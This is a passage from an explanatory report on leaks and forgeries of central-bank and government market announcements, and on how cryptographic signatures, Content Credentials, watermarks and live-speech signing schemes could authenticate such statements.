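| Fed embargoes, 1997 to 2013 | Suspected leaks | People who knew the decision early |
| Fed decision, September 2013 | Disputed | News held near the exchanges before release |
| Avon takeover bid, May 2015 | Forgery | A filing system open to outsiders |
| Fed minutes, July 2016 | Leak | The equipment that cuts off the lock-up room |
| Bank of England press conferences, 2019 | Leak | A supplier's audio equipment |
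| SEC post on X, January 2024 | Forgery | The phone number linked to the account |
| OBR forecast, November 2025 | Leak | A guessable web address |

### Chicago and New York, September 2013

On 18 September 2013 the Fed left its monthly bond purchases unchanged, though most traders had expected it to begin reducing, or "tapering", them. Prices jumped at exactly 2:00 p.m., and Nanex's *Einstein And The Great Fed Robbery* (2013) argued that they had jumped too soon.

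Nanex, a market data company, estimated that news takes a little under two milliseconds to travel from Washington to the New York markets and about seven to reach Chicago. New York should therefore react about five milliseconds before Chicago, as it did after two jobs reports that year. This time both reacted in the same millisecond, within about a millisecond of 2:00. Even light takes more than three milliseconds to travel the roughly 600 miles from Washington to Chicago, so if the timestamps were right, the news was in Chicago before its official release.

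Nanex offered two explanations. A news organisation could have placed a short machine-readable message, in effect "no taper", on servers beside the exchanges in both cities and set it to go out at 2:00. Or somebody could have leaked the decision to a large trading firm, which programmed its computers to start buying on the hour. Nanex thought a leak more likely. It argued that news services' clocks were often up to 15 milliseconds fast or slow, and that reporters in a lock-up could not have sent anything out.

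FIA PTG (2013), an industry group of firms that trade with their own money, rejected the second argument. It understood that the Fed had replaced the lock-up with an embargo in March 2013. Reporters promised not to publish before 2:00, but their employers could still load the news onto servers in other cities beforehand, so simultaneous trading would be expected. The group could not confirm this with the Fed, and it had an interest in the answer because it represents the kind of firms under suspicion.

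Zaatour and Tyč (2013), in *The Fed Robbery Revisited*, repeated the analysis with timestamps from the exchanges' own data feeds. Their results were consistent with a simultaneous release in both trading centres at exactly 2:00:00. This fits the preloaded-servers explanation well, but a firm with a leaked decision could have produced the same pattern by setting its machines to start at 2:00. Such a firm would have had little reason to wait, though, since it could have bought more cheaply a minute earlier, so preloaded servers are the more likely explanation.

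The Fed first responded by saying that news organisations agree to withhold embargoed information and that it would talk to them (AP, *Fed concerned about early trading after meeting*, 2013). A month later it introduced the lock-up with data lines under its own control (Crutsinger, *Fed announces enhanced news security procedures*, 2013). With those lines closed until 2:00, no agency should be able to get the news to Chicago before then.

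That arrangement depends on the Fed's equipment working. On 6 July 2016, a technical error in the system that disconnects and reconnects the room let one news organisation send part of the Fed's minutes early, while others had trouble transmitting at all, according to a Fed statement that Roush (2016) published.

### Signs of trading during Fed embargoes

The 2013 episode concerned a few milliseconds, but a longer embargo gives a dishonest recipient more time. *Can information be locked up?* (Bernile, Hu and Tang, 2016) looked for signs that someone had used that time by examining trading around 126 scheduled Fed announcements between September 1997 and June 2013, mainly in futures on the S&P 500 share index.

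They could not see who was trading or why, so they measured whether buyers or sellers were pushing harder:

order imbalance = (buyers' trades − sellers' trades) / (buyers' trades + sellers' trades)

If buyers start 5,500 trades and sellers start 4,500, the imbalance is 1,000 / 10,000, or 10%. The researchers then tested whether the imbalance before an announcement matched the direction in which the news later moved prices.

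In the last half hour before the 25 announcements that Bernile and colleagues classed as surprises, the imbalance leaned towards the coming news by 8.4 to 9.4 percentage points more than it did before other announcements. The usual imbalance in this market is below 1%. There was no sign of the lean in the previous half hour, and it was clearest between 20 and 10 minutes before the release. Bernile and colleagues had no official figure for the length of the Fed's lock-ups, so they assumed 30 minutes, the length used for other US statistics.

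They estimated how much informed traders could have earned by selling 5, 10 or 30 minutes after the news. They got the low figure, $4.5 million across all 25 surprises and all the markets they studied, by assuming that only the difference between buying and selling came from people who knew the decision. They got the high figure, $210.5 million, by assuming that an informed trader was on the winning side of every trade. The averages per surprise are about $180,000 and $8.4 million. The high figure is far above any realistic estimate, because most people trading in that half hour must have had ordinary reasons.

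Timing is the best evidence for a leak, because someone who was just good at predicting the Fed could have traded an hour earlier. But the researchers could not tell whether there was a leak at all or, if there was, whether it came from reporters or Fed insiders. They found nothing similar before releases of jobs, inflation and growth figures, which reporters also saw early. This is only limited reassurance, because those figures come out at 8:30 a.m., when futures trading is thin and a large informed order would stand out.

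The study's definition of a surprise is a weakness. Bernile and colleagues compared the announced rate with the average rate implied by futures the day before, including contracts for later months. This measure counted seven of the eight meetings in 2005 as surprises, although the Fed raised its rate by a quarter point at every meeting that year and had led traders to expect it. Under a more standard measure, only four announcements were surprises and the effect was no longer statistically significant. The effect did hold when the researchers used only contracts expiring within three months, which left 16 surprises. The study gives reasonable grounds for suspecting leaks, but its dollar figures are too uncertain to show how much anyone made from them.

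### The Bank of England's audio feed

An outside supplier to the Bank of England found a way to sell faster access to its press conferences. The Bank had hired Encoded Media to stream them on YouTube. According to a review by the Bank of England (2020), the company's contractor is believed to have installed equipment in the building in 2017 that supported a separate audio feed. He then asked Bank staff to make sure it was switched on during press conferences. When the Bank announced the misuse, it explained that it had understood the feed to be a back-up in case the video failed (Bank of England, 2019).

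Statisma News, an affiliate of Encoded Media, offered subscribers the audio, which takes less data than video and reaches listeners sooner. *The Times* put the possible head start at five to eight seconds, according to ARY News' *Bank of England audio leak gave head start on briefings*. That is long enough for a trading firm to act on a governor's answer before viewers of the official stream hear it. The rate decisions were already public by then, and the Bank was confident that nobody had compromised them.

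The Bank missed several warnings. In late 2018 an outsider made a specific allegation about the feed, but staff did not investigate it fully because they believed such misuse was impossible. Some companies used social media to advertise "fast access" to the Bank's press conferences. The European Central Bank announced its own fast audio feed in September 2019, reportedly because of similar worries. The contract gave the supplier access to sensitive events but was too small to trigger a full check of the company.

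The Bank cut the company off, referred the case to the financial regulator, and built its own fast audio feed for everyone. The public feed removes the advantage subscribers were paying for.

The subscribers heard the real governor through a channel that the Bank did not control, and no one has suggested that the sound was altered. But whoever ran such a feed could, in principle, insert a sentence in a cloned voice. Listeners would have no picture to compare with the voice, and they would be paying to trade before the official video arrived.

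### A forecast at a guessable address

The OBR publishes its forecast for the economy and public finances when the UK finance minister finishes the annual Budget speech. On 26 November 2025, the forecast was online almost an hour before the speech began. This timeline is from the NCSC report, which drew on server logs and the OBR's own investigation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:22 on 25 November | Somebody first tries the address at which the forecast will appear |
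| 11:30 to 11:35 on 26 November | The web developer uploads the file to what staff believe is a private draft area |
| 11:35 | The first full download succeeds |
| 11:41 | Reuters publishes a headline from the forecast, after about 13 downloads |
| 11:43 | A journalist from another outlet alerts the OBR |
| 11:53 | Staff try to take the file down, but heavy traffic has overloaded the site |
| 12:07 | The developer renames the file |
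| 12:15 | The OBR confirms the error on its website and on X |
| 12:34 | The chancellor begins her speech |
| 16:16 | The last stored copy goes out to a reader |

The OBR's documents followed a naming pattern, so a reader could work out the new address from the previous year's, as the BBC (2025) explained. The OBR used an add-on to control when people could download files, but with a setting that let readers open documents directly in a browser. That setting also exposed each file's real address, where the time restriction did not apply, so nobody had to break in to read a document early.

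The NCSC counted 534 attempts to open the file before it existed. Of these, 520 had the same unusual browser signature and came every 60 to 90 seconds for hours at a time, so they were almost certainly automated. One of the network addresses behind those attempts got the first copy. By the end of the episode, the file had been downloaded at least 24,701 times.

The March 2025 forecast had also leaked. The logs show 16 successful requests for it while the chancellor was still speaking. Reuters has said it obtained that forecast early, according to HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026). The logs for earlier forecasts no longer exist.

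The effect on prices is harder to establish. UK government bond prices swung as investors tried to digest the figures, according to the investment firm AJ Bell's *Like watching Match of the Day when you already know the scores*. But the extent of any effect on market behaviour was unknown, according to a statement to the House of Commons on 1 December (text in Westminster Brief's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts*).

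For 34 minutes after the first headline, traders had no official word on whether the figures were real. Anyone who could open the file had good evidence that they were, because it was at the OBR's own address. But it was published at the wrong time, so a trader who strictly applied the rule about place and time would have rejected a genuine document. Others could not check at all, because the website had failed under heavy traffic. A forger who circulates a "leaked" forecast before a future Budget can now point to a real precedent.

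Removing a document also took longer than publishing it. The site's password protection did not stop downloads, and Cloudflare kept serving cached copies for four hours after the developer renamed the file. The OBR would have had the same difficulty withdrawing a false forecast planted on the site by an intruder.

The Treasury published the March 2026 forecast on GOV.UK, the government's main website, which has built-in tools for releasing documents at a set time. The OBR's *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (June 2026) describes an interim arrangement that uses both GOV.UK and the OBR's own site. Readers can then use one site if the other fails, but they need to know which to believe if the two differ. The Treasury, the OBR and the Bank of England also agreed to write a protocol for handling future early releases, drawing on the Bank's existing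 plans for a leaked rate decision. They aimed to have it ready well before the 2026 Budget.

### A false takeover bid on the SEC's system

On 14 May 2015 a document appeared on EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings, in which a firm named PTG Capital Partners offered to buy the cosmetics company Avon for $18.75 a share, almost three times the market price. The firm's name resembled that of TPG, a real private equity company. Avon's shares rose by as much as 20% before Avon said it had received no such offer. The following month the SEC sued a Bulgarian man, Nedko Nedev, accusing him of being responsible for the false filing and of trading on the price rise.

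Unlike whoever hijacked the X account, the filer of this forgery did not need to take anything over. EDGAR is designed to accept documents from outsiders, and the SEC does not confirm each bid before the public sees it. A trader who opened the filing would have had a secure connection to the SEC's real website and an unaltered copy of the filer's submission. To catch the forgery, she had to ask Avon, look up the bidder, or question why anyone would offer nearly triple the market price.

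The SEC's rule about its own announcements does not cover filings from companies and investors, which appear on the same website as the Commission's decisions. An address on that site therefore shows that the SEC published a document, but not necessarily that the SEC wrote it. Central banks have less of this problem because outsiders cannot normally post on their sites.

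## How would cryptographic signing of statements and live speech work?

A digital signature travels with the statement, unlike the proof from a secure connection, so a trader can check a copy that reached her through a news agency, an email or a stranger's post.

### One signed rate decision

Suppose the Fed signed the decision it plans to publish at 2:00 p.m. on 9 December 2026.

1. Fed staff generate a key pair on a machine they use for nothing else. The secret key never leaves that machine, and the public key goes to anyone who wants it.
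2. A certificate authority confirms that the public key comes from the Fed and signs a certificate linking the two.
3. Trading firms download the certificate days before the meeting and store it.
4. Once the committee has agreed its statement, the machine reduces the text to a hash, a string of fixed length (commonly 256 bits) that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
5. The machine computes a signature from the hash and the secret key.
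6. At 2:00 the Fed publishes the statement and the signature together. A trading program hashes the text it received, checks the signature against that hash, and trades only if the check succeeds.

The last two steps use these operations:

signature = sign(secret key, hash)

verify(public key, hash, signature) = true or false

RSA, an older signature method, shows the idea with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the secret key is 7, and the statement's hash is 5. To sign, the Fed raises 5 to the power of 7, which gives 78,125, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 14. To check, the trader raises 14 to the power of 3, which gives 2,744. The remainder after dividing by 33 is 5, which matches the hash. If somebody had changed the statement so that its hash became 6, the check would fail. An outsider could work out this secret key by splitting 33 into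 3 × 11, so real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which ordinary computers cannot split in any useful time.

The certificate can be exploited in the same way as the lookalike domain in the Vinci hoax. A forger could register a company with a name such as Federal Reserve Communications, get a genuine certificate for it, and validly sign a false announcement of a rate cut. A trading program should therefore accept rate decisions only under the certificate its firm stored beforehand. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026), a study of AI video services, describes an earlier check on 173 videos that ignored warnings about untrusted signers without requiring a particular signer. The study's stricter check overrides such a warning only after separately confirming the signer's certificate chain.

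Computers can sign data and check signatures quickly. The system in *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 3.17 milliseconds on one processor core to find and verify a signature hidden in a ten-second audio clip. The system in *Is this my president speaking?* (Shahid and Roy, 2023) took 157 milliseconds to analyse a stretch of speech, sign the result and turn it into a QR code. Signing or verifying is only one step in each total, and normally takes an ordinary processor well under a millisecond.

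A delay of that size hardly matters for a Fed statement, because half of the direct market reaction takes about a second. It matters more for economic figures, where trading firms compete over microseconds. The slowest step would be checking with another computer that the certificate is still valid, which can take tens of milliseconds, so a firm would do that shortly before 2:00.

The Fed could sign a statement well before its release, but it would have to keep the signature secret until then. Anyone with the signature and the public key could check likely versions of the statement until one passed. Because the Fed reuses most of its wording, a program might find the right text by trying many small variations. Staff could prevent this by adding a long random number to the signed text and revealing it only at the 2:00 release. But if the full signed text leaked with its signature, everyone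 who received it could verify that it was authentic.

### Date, number and expiry

To stop someone from passing off an old decision as new, the Fed would have to sign some facts about the statement along with its words.

| Signed item | Example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer and type | Federal Open Market Committee, rate decision | Passing off one official's speech as a decision |
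| Time of issue | 9 December 2026, 2:00 p.m. | Presenting an old decision as today's |
| Serial number | Decision 8 of 2026 | Hiding a decision or changing the order |
| Expiry | 9 December 2026, 2:10 p.m. | Automatic trading on a late copy |
| Text | The full statement | Changed wording |

The trading program stores the last serial number it received. If that number is 7 and another statement numbered 7 arrives, the program ignores the copy. If number 9 arrives instead, the program has missed a decision. Two different statements numbered 8 would mean that the Fed had made a mistake or lost control of its key.

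Programs use the expiry in the table to determine when to stop treating the decision as news. The certificate has its own expiry date, after which a signature can fail its check. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an image from a trial by Arizona's secretary of state that passed its check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. A central bank needs people to be able to confirm its decisions for decades. The usual solution is a time stamp, in which an independent service signs the signature together with the current time. This proves that the signature existed while the certificate was valid.

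Golaszewski and colleagues found that the time stamps in Content Credentials don't give this protection reliably. The time stamp covers the signature, but the data the author signed doesn't refer to the time stamp. An attacker can therefore replace it, and the checking tools will display the new date without a warning. The researchers suggest putting a signed time inside the author's own data, as in the table. A central bank could use both this signed time and the separate time stamp, since its own clock alone would not convince someone who suspected it of backdating.

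### Stolen keys

A thief with the secret key could sign any statement, and it would pass every check. The Fed would respond by revoking the key's certificate, which means cancelling it and announcing that readers should no longer trust the key. Readers' software checks for revocation either by downloading a list of cancelled certificates or by querying the certificate authority about one certificate at a time.

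Revoking a certificate works only if the software verifying a signature checks for revocation. The rules for Content Credentials make this check optional. For privacy reasons, they also forbid lists of revoked certificates and allow only queries about individual ones. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that lists protect privacy better, because a query reveals to the authority which certificate someone is checking. They also give an example of tools skipping the check. A user named Adam Horshack had got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-made image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When the researchers tested the image in 2026, an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

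Even prompt revocation of a stolen key would probably come too late for the first false statement. The market would react within seconds, and a thief would need only one. Revocation would still limit later damage, but it would also raise doubts about older statements signed with the same key. An independent time stamp would help here too, by showing which of them the Fed signed before the theft.

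### Several signers and a public log

The Fed could make its signing authority harder to steal by requiring several officials to sign. It might give key devices to five people and require three of them to approve each statement. The trading program could check for three separate signatures, or each device could hold a share of a single key, so that any three together can produce one ordinary signature.

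Suppose three of five officials must sign each statement, each using their own device, and a thief has a 1% chance of getting any one device in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least three devices is about 1 in 100,000. This understates the risk, because the same phishing campaign could catch several officials. Requiring more signers makes theft harder, but it also makes signing slower and less certain. If each official is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others, at least three of the five are reachable 99% of the time, but all five are reachable only 59% of the time. Joint signing also gives a second person the chance to notice a wrong draft, if that person reads it.

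A public log would expose a signature that the Fed did not intend. The log's operator adds a hash of every signed statement to a list that anyone can read. Each new entry depends mathematically on the earlier ones, so nobody can delete or change an old entry unnoticed. Operators usually arrange the entries as a tree, so proving that one statement is among a million takes only about 20 hashes. Chrome and Safari already require this kind of public logging for website certificates.

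Trading programs would then refuse any statement without proof of logging. A thief with the Fed's signing key would have to log a false statement for the programs to accept it, and the Fed's monitoring software would find it there. The log would be useful to traders only if it updated within a second or so, but operators of some website certificate logs have up to a day to add an entry.

A log would also reveal when a certificate authority had issued a certificate in the Fed's name to somebody else. It couldn't stop the first trades on a false statement, but it would shorten the time before the Fed discovers the theft and issues a denial.

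### Content Credentials

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, is the main standard for carrying a signature inside an audio or video file. It describes a package called a manifest. For a press conference video, the manifest would contain statements, known as assertions, that record who made the file, which edits they made, and a hash that ties the record to that file. Software gathers the assertions into a claim, signs the claim, and attaches the manifest to the file. The standard covers common formats for images, video, audio and documents, including MP4, MP3 and PDF.

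According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a checking tool gives one of three results. "Trusted" means that the record is intact and its signer is on C2PA's list. "Valid" means only that the record is intact, so a forger can get this result by signing a fake with their own certificate. The third result is that the tool finds no credentials. In an early version of the standard, tools treated self-issued certificates as trusted, according to *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its Australian, British and Canadian counterparts. C2PA has since fixed this.

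The standard also lets a device leave some parts of a file unsigned, for example so that someone can remove a location for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and an approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. They concluded that nobody should yet rely on Content Credentials for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures.

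C2PA presents its certification programme as an independent sign that a product follows the standard and meets minimum security requirements. Golaszewski and colleagues say that certification relies mostly on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines the source code. They say version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. The NSA, however, argued in 2025 that the standard's immaturity should not stop organisations from starting to use it.

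The two positions are closer for a central bank than for a photo agency. Golaszewski and colleagues found weaknesses in how the standard uses cryptography and in the rules for tools that check files, but they did not break the cryptography itself. A trading firm that writes its own tool could accept only one certificate, check every time whether it had been revoked, and reject files with unsigned parts. A member of the public using a phone app would have to accept whatever its makers decided.

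Checking a signature cannot expose a fake that the authority itself signed. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that a signature covers only the data the signing software receives, and that the software cannot verify whether a camera captured it. If an intruder replaced a video just before the press office signed it, the fake would carry a valid official signature.

### Why ordinary handling breaks a signature

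A file's hash changes completely when anything in the file changes. This exposes tampering, but it also means that harmless handling, such as compressing a video or cropping a photograph, invalidates the signature. Filming a television screen creates a new, unsigned file.

Software often discards the manifest too. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* used FFmpeg, a free tool on which much video software relies, to convert videos from four companies that attach Content Credentials. Every conversion removed the manifest, even when it changed only the type of file and not the picture. A viewer who receives such a copy sees a file without credentials and no sign of tampering.

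Some researchers are designing signatures that tolerate particular edits. In *JPEGs Just Got Snipped*, Perazzo, Mattei and colleagues (2025) present one that survives cropping. The signer divides the picture into blocks and signs each block together with its position:

block signature = secret key × hash(row, column, block)

The hash here is a point on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Whoever crops the picture adds up the signatures of the remaining blocks and attaches only the sum, which can be done without the secret key. The reader's software hashes the remaining blocks and checks them all against that sum at once. A picture of 1,024 by 768 pixels, divided into squares eight pixels wide, has 12,288 blocks, each with its own signature. A cropped copy needs only two signatures, the sum and one that authenticates the picture's temporary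 key. The signer uses a new temporary key for each picture, so a signed block moved from one picture into another would fail the check.

Compression breaks this signature as well. Another researcher has designed one that survives compression but not cropping, and according to Perazzo and colleagues, designing a compact signature that survives both is an open problem. A signature that tolerates cropping also poses a risk for official documents, because somebody could crop an image of a statement down to one sentence about an option the committee rejected, and the signature would still verify.

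### Recovering the link with watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a faint pattern in the sound or picture that people do not notice but software can find. A fingerprint is a short numerical summary of how a recording sounds or looks, which its publisher keeps in a database. C2PA's Durable Content Credentials combine both with the manifest.

Suppose a central bank publishes a signed video of its governor and a social media site compresses it, destroying the manifest, which is the signed record attached to the file. The viewer's software reads an identifying number from the watermark and uses it to fetch the record from the bank's database. If the watermark is missing too, the software computes a fingerprint of the video and looks for the closest match. C2PA warns that watermarks hold little data and can be removed or faked, and that fingerprint matches are probable rather than exact.

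Yang and colleagues went further and wrote a complete digital signature into the sound. They tested it on 1,905 ten-second clips of read speech. After compressing, filtering or trimming the clips, they could still verify between 98.3% and 99.8% of them. The software never accepted an unsigned clip or one checked against the wrong key. The signature lowers the sound quality somewhat, and signed clips scored 3.82 on a speech quality scale that runs to about 4.6. A clip has to last at least 4.09 seconds to hold the signature, so the method can't protect a three-second excerpt.

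By default, the signature covers a short message hidden in the clip, not the sound itself. An attacker could copy the hidden pattern from a genuine recording into a clip of a cloned voice, and the check would confirm that the bank had signed the message. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) describes the same weakness in a related method for video. Watermarks that point to a database also share this weakness, according to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), because a forger can make new content that links to somebody else's genuine record.

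One defence against transplanted marks is to tie each mark to the sound around it. Yang and colleagues offer an optional mode that also signs a rough description of the audio, and it rejected every transplanted mark they tried. *SpeechVerifier* (2025) hides a fingerprint of the speech in the audio itself, so software can compare the two without the original recording. The simplest defence is for the viewer to watch the linked original and check whether the governor says the same thing.

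The audio signature does not cover a recording of sound played through a loudspeaker, such as one a reporter makes by holding a phone up to a speaker in a briefing room.

### Signing a live stream

A central bank can sign a written decision before releasing it, but when a governor answers questions live, there is no finished file to sign. The bank can instead sign the video stream piece by piece. Video players already receive live streams as a series of segments, typically one to ten seconds long, according to the video security company Irdeto.

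C2PA's standard has two methods for signing live streams. *Manifest Box Validation*, from the streaming industry trade group SVTA, documents one in which each segment carries its own full manifest and identifies the previous one, so the player can detect removed or reordered segments. SVTA's *VSI/EMSG Validation* explains the other, in which the stream starts with one full manifest and a set of temporary keys, and each later segment carries only a small signature made with one of those keys.

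The second method adds much less data to the stream. Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026) reports an increase of 0.56%, compared with about 5% in earlier work that put a full manifest in every segment of low-quality streams. The company also built a simulation of an attacker who retransmits leaked footage inside a different stream. The bandwidth figure does not measure how well the method resists such attacks.

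Signing the Bank of England's misused audio feed would have exposed any sentence inserted into it, provided that subscribers' software checked for the Bank's signature. It would not have stopped subscribers from hearing the genuine words early. Verification also lags behind the audio, because the player can check a segment only after all of it has arrived. With ten-second segments, a trader might hear a remark several seconds before her software confirms it.

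Phone calls need another approach. *CallShield* (2026) hides an authentication code in the caller's voice, which the listener's device checks during the call. The two sides must agree on a key beforehand, so the method could suit a press office and the newsrooms that regularly call it, but not the general public.

### Signing words in the room

Signing the official stream does not authenticate the recordings that other people make of a speech. *WordSig* (Critch, 2022), by a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that speakers sign their own words in view of every camera. A phone would listen to the speaker and display a changing QR code.

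The phone divides the speech into segments of about two seconds. The first code contains the speaker's certificate. Each later code contains the words of the current segment and a signature on the words of the previous one. Anyone who films the speech records the codes as well. A viewer's app then reads them, checks the certificate and every signature, and compares the signed words with the words on the screen.

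Critch meant the sequence to stop editors from moving words out of context, but the algorithm he printed does not achieve this. Each signature covers only one segment's words, and anyone can make a QR code. If a governor says "we will", "not" and "cut rates" in three separate segments, an editor could delete the middle one, generate new codes that pair the remaining words with their genuine signatures, and pass the check. Signing each segment together with the previous segment's signature would prevent this. The signed words also include no date, so a whole speech from last year would pass as new.

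Critch also notes that the system authenticates only the words, so a forger could put a police chief's signed statement that "this man is not a fugitive" into a video showing a different man. He adds that an app protects only people who scan the codes, and that a forger could distribute a fake app. He reported no tests of the system.

Shahid and Roy built and tested a related system called TalkLock. They decided against signing a transcript because speech recognition software near the speaker and software working from a distant recording may produce different transcripts, which would cause false alarms. A transcript also omits tone, pitch and speed, so signing it would not expose manipulations like the slowed-down video that made the US politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk.

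TalkLock signs measurements of the sound instead. For each second of speech, it records 150 numbers describing how loudness changes and how energy is spread across frequencies. Every QR code carries the numbers for the last two seconds, a counter and a digital signature, 666 bytes in all. Because neighbouring codes overlap, an editor who swaps in one second from another speech also has to match the seconds on either side. A neural network checks whether the sound in a recording is close enough to the signed numbers.

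Shahid and Roy report 94.4% accuracy in their abstract, but the average across all the voices, languages, rooms, noises and distances they tried was 87.59%. With four people speaking live, it was 85%. Accuracy fell to chance when background noise was as loud as the speech. Checking one second of speech took 1.2 seconds, so a viewer's computer would fall steadily behind a live broadcast. The speech also can't be checked if the camera misses the QR code.

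### Signing with light

A newer system, VeriLight, replaces the visible code with light that people do not notice. In *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures (Extended Version)*, Schwartz, Yan and colleagues (2025) place a camera and a small projector near the speaker. Every four and a half seconds, software summarises the speaker's identity and the movements of the face and lips in 150-bit strings. It adds the date, a counter and an authentication code, and the projector flickers the result faintly onto a wall or podium. Any phone filming the speech also records the flicker. Software can later recover the data from a video and compare it with the face in that video.

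The researchers filmed 20 people reading aloud and made more than 2,000 deepfakes from the recordings, some with a different face and some with different speech. VeriLight flagged all the fakes in which it could find the light signal. Ten detectors that look for flaws in the picture did much worse on the same videos. Most of VeriLight's errors were genuine videos that it classified as fake. It could not find the light signal in 36 of 2,400 videos, all from one person's session.

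Very short edits are harder to catch. When the researchers changed only 10% to 20% of a 4.5-second stretch, the system scored 0.72 at separating real from altered footage, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Such an edit can be as short as 0.45 seconds, which is long enough to say "not". The system also examines only the picture, so a cloned voice over untouched footage would pass, although the lips would not match the words.

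The conditions would be awkward for a press conference. The camera has to stay still, keep the patch of light in the picture, and be within about three metres unless it zooms in. In tests, a laptop took 86 seconds to check a 30-second video, though the researchers expect better hardware to cut this sharply.

VeriLight also gives up an important advantage of digital signatures. A digital signature was too long for the flicker to carry, so VeriLight uses a shorter code that depends on a shared secret key. Anyone who can check such a code can also forge one, so the proposed design has a secure online service hold the keys and do the checking. Viewers would have to trust that service, and an intruder who broke into it could produce valid codes for fakes.

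### What a missing signature means

All of these methods can confirm a genuine statement, but a trader in doubt is more often looking at an unsigned one, and guidance on what to conclude from a missing signature conflicts. The NSA and its partners say that missing credentials should not automatically make a file less trustworthy, because its owner may have withheld them for privacy or lacked the technology. C2PA advises caution. Critch hoped that people would eventually distrust unsigned important announcements by default.

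The right advice depends on the share s of genuine statements that still have their signatures when they reach the reader. If no forger has the key, every fake arrives unsigned, and so does a share 1 − s of the genuine statements. A missing signature therefore multiplies the odds that a statement is fake by 1 / (1 − s). The table applies this to a suspicious clip that a trader initially gives a one-in-ten chance of being fake.

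| Genuine statements that arrive signed | Effect on the odds of a fake | Chance that an unsigned clip is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 1.1 | 11% |
| 50% | × 2 | 18% |
| 90% | × 10 | 53% |
| 99% | × 100 | 92% |

An authority that signs half of its statements gives readers almost no help in judging the unsigned ones. Signing everything isn't enough either if copies lose their signatures before they reach readers. If a central bank signed every clip but social media sites stripped the signatures from nine copies in ten, a trader who saw only the copies on those sites would be in the situation shown in the first row of the table. She could infer more from a missing signature on a data feed that normally delivers signatures intact.

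No authority can sign everything that people might attribute to it, but it can promise to sign certain kinds of statement. A central bank, for example, could promise to sign every rate decision from a stated date and deliver it through channels that preserve the signature. An unsigned rate decision would then almost certainly be fake, though a missing signature on an interview would not show whether the interview was real. People could rely on this only if the bank signed every decision, even when the signing machine failed or too few keyholders could be reached.

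## Who has signed official content, and do readers check?

Governments have digitally signed laws and other official texts for more than a decade, which shows that institutions can keep a promise to sign every document of a certain kind. Signed photographs and videos are newer and much rarer. Most of their problems begin after publication, when social media platforms remove the signatures or readers ignore them.

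### Signed laws and documents

The EU publishes its laws in the Official Journal of the European Union. Council Regulation 216/2013 made the electronic edition the legally authentic one from 1 July 2013 and requires it to carry an electronic signature. If the publishing system fails and a law cannot wait, the printed edition becomes the authentic one. A central bank that promised to sign every rate decision would need a similar rule for when its signing system failed.

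The US Government Publishing Office digitally signs PDF copies of congressional bills, laws and the Federal Register. A forger could copy the eagle emblem it prints on them, but PDF software can check the signature when someone opens the file. The signature helps a lawyer or librarian confirm years later that a text is intact. It is of little use to traders, because an SEC decision appears on the agency's website before it reaches the Federal Register.

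Cambodia and Mexico have put QR codes on government documents so that recipients can check where the documents came from, according to New America's *Byting Back* (2024). Recipients still have to check which website the code opens, because a forger can print a code that leads to an imitation site.

### The White House plan

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to develop guidance on authenticating government content, so that Americans could easily tell when a message really came from their government. Days later an official said the White House would work with C2PA on labelling official content, New America reported.

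In February 2024, a month after the fake Biden phone message in New Hampshire, White House AI adviser Ben Buchanan said officials were exploring ways to cryptographically sign videos of the president. He gave few details and expected this to take longer than getting AI companies to watermark their output, according to SC Media's *Deepfake-proofing the president*. The plan seems to have gone no further. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025.

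Other American efforts have been small. Congress ordered the Pentagon to test in a pilot whether it could attach such credentials to its own media. An Adobe executive said at *We Hold These Truths*, an event at the Washington think tank CSIS, that by March 2023 a communications office for Democrats in the California Assembly was adding Content Credentials to its published photographs. The office already used Photoshop, which had the feature built in.

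### An embassy in Guinea

The US embassy in Conakry, Guinea, ran a more ambitious pilot in 2025 to let Guineans check whether a picture came from the embassy. Early that year, deepfakes had shown the French ambassador and Guinean politicians in compromising situations, and another video had falsely claimed that US forces were training Guinean troops to attack civilians.

Most Guineans saw the embassy's pictures on Facebook, which strips Content Credentials. So the embassy hired Digimarc, a watermarking company, to build a tool that added both the credentials and an invisible watermark to photographs before publication. If Facebook removed the credentials, software could use the watermark to find them again. Staff used the tool mainly on pictures of US diplomats and officials.

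A website then showed users whether a picture came from the embassy or had valid credentials from somebody else. But users had to download the picture and upload it to the site. Digimarc's adviser Dom Guinard admitted in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *How the U.S. Embassy in Guinea fights misinformation with digital watermarks* that this was not the best experience. Phone browsers did not support the kind of extension that would have checked pictures automatically.

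The embassy ran a campaign called "Verify Before You Share" and printed a visible prompt on its pictures directing people to the checking site. A forger could print a similar prompt leading to a fake site, so people need to know the real address from a source other than the prompt.

Guinard reported positive comments on the embassy's social media, but did not say how many people used the site or whether they believed fewer fakes. His company supplied the technology, so his account is evidence that the system can work but very weak evidence that people use it. The pilot covered still images, although two of the incidents that prompted it involved video.

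### Central banks

As of December 2026, no central bank appears to sign its rate decisions or its governor's videos in a way the public can check. This is hard to confirm because a bank could add signatures to its PDF files without announcing it.

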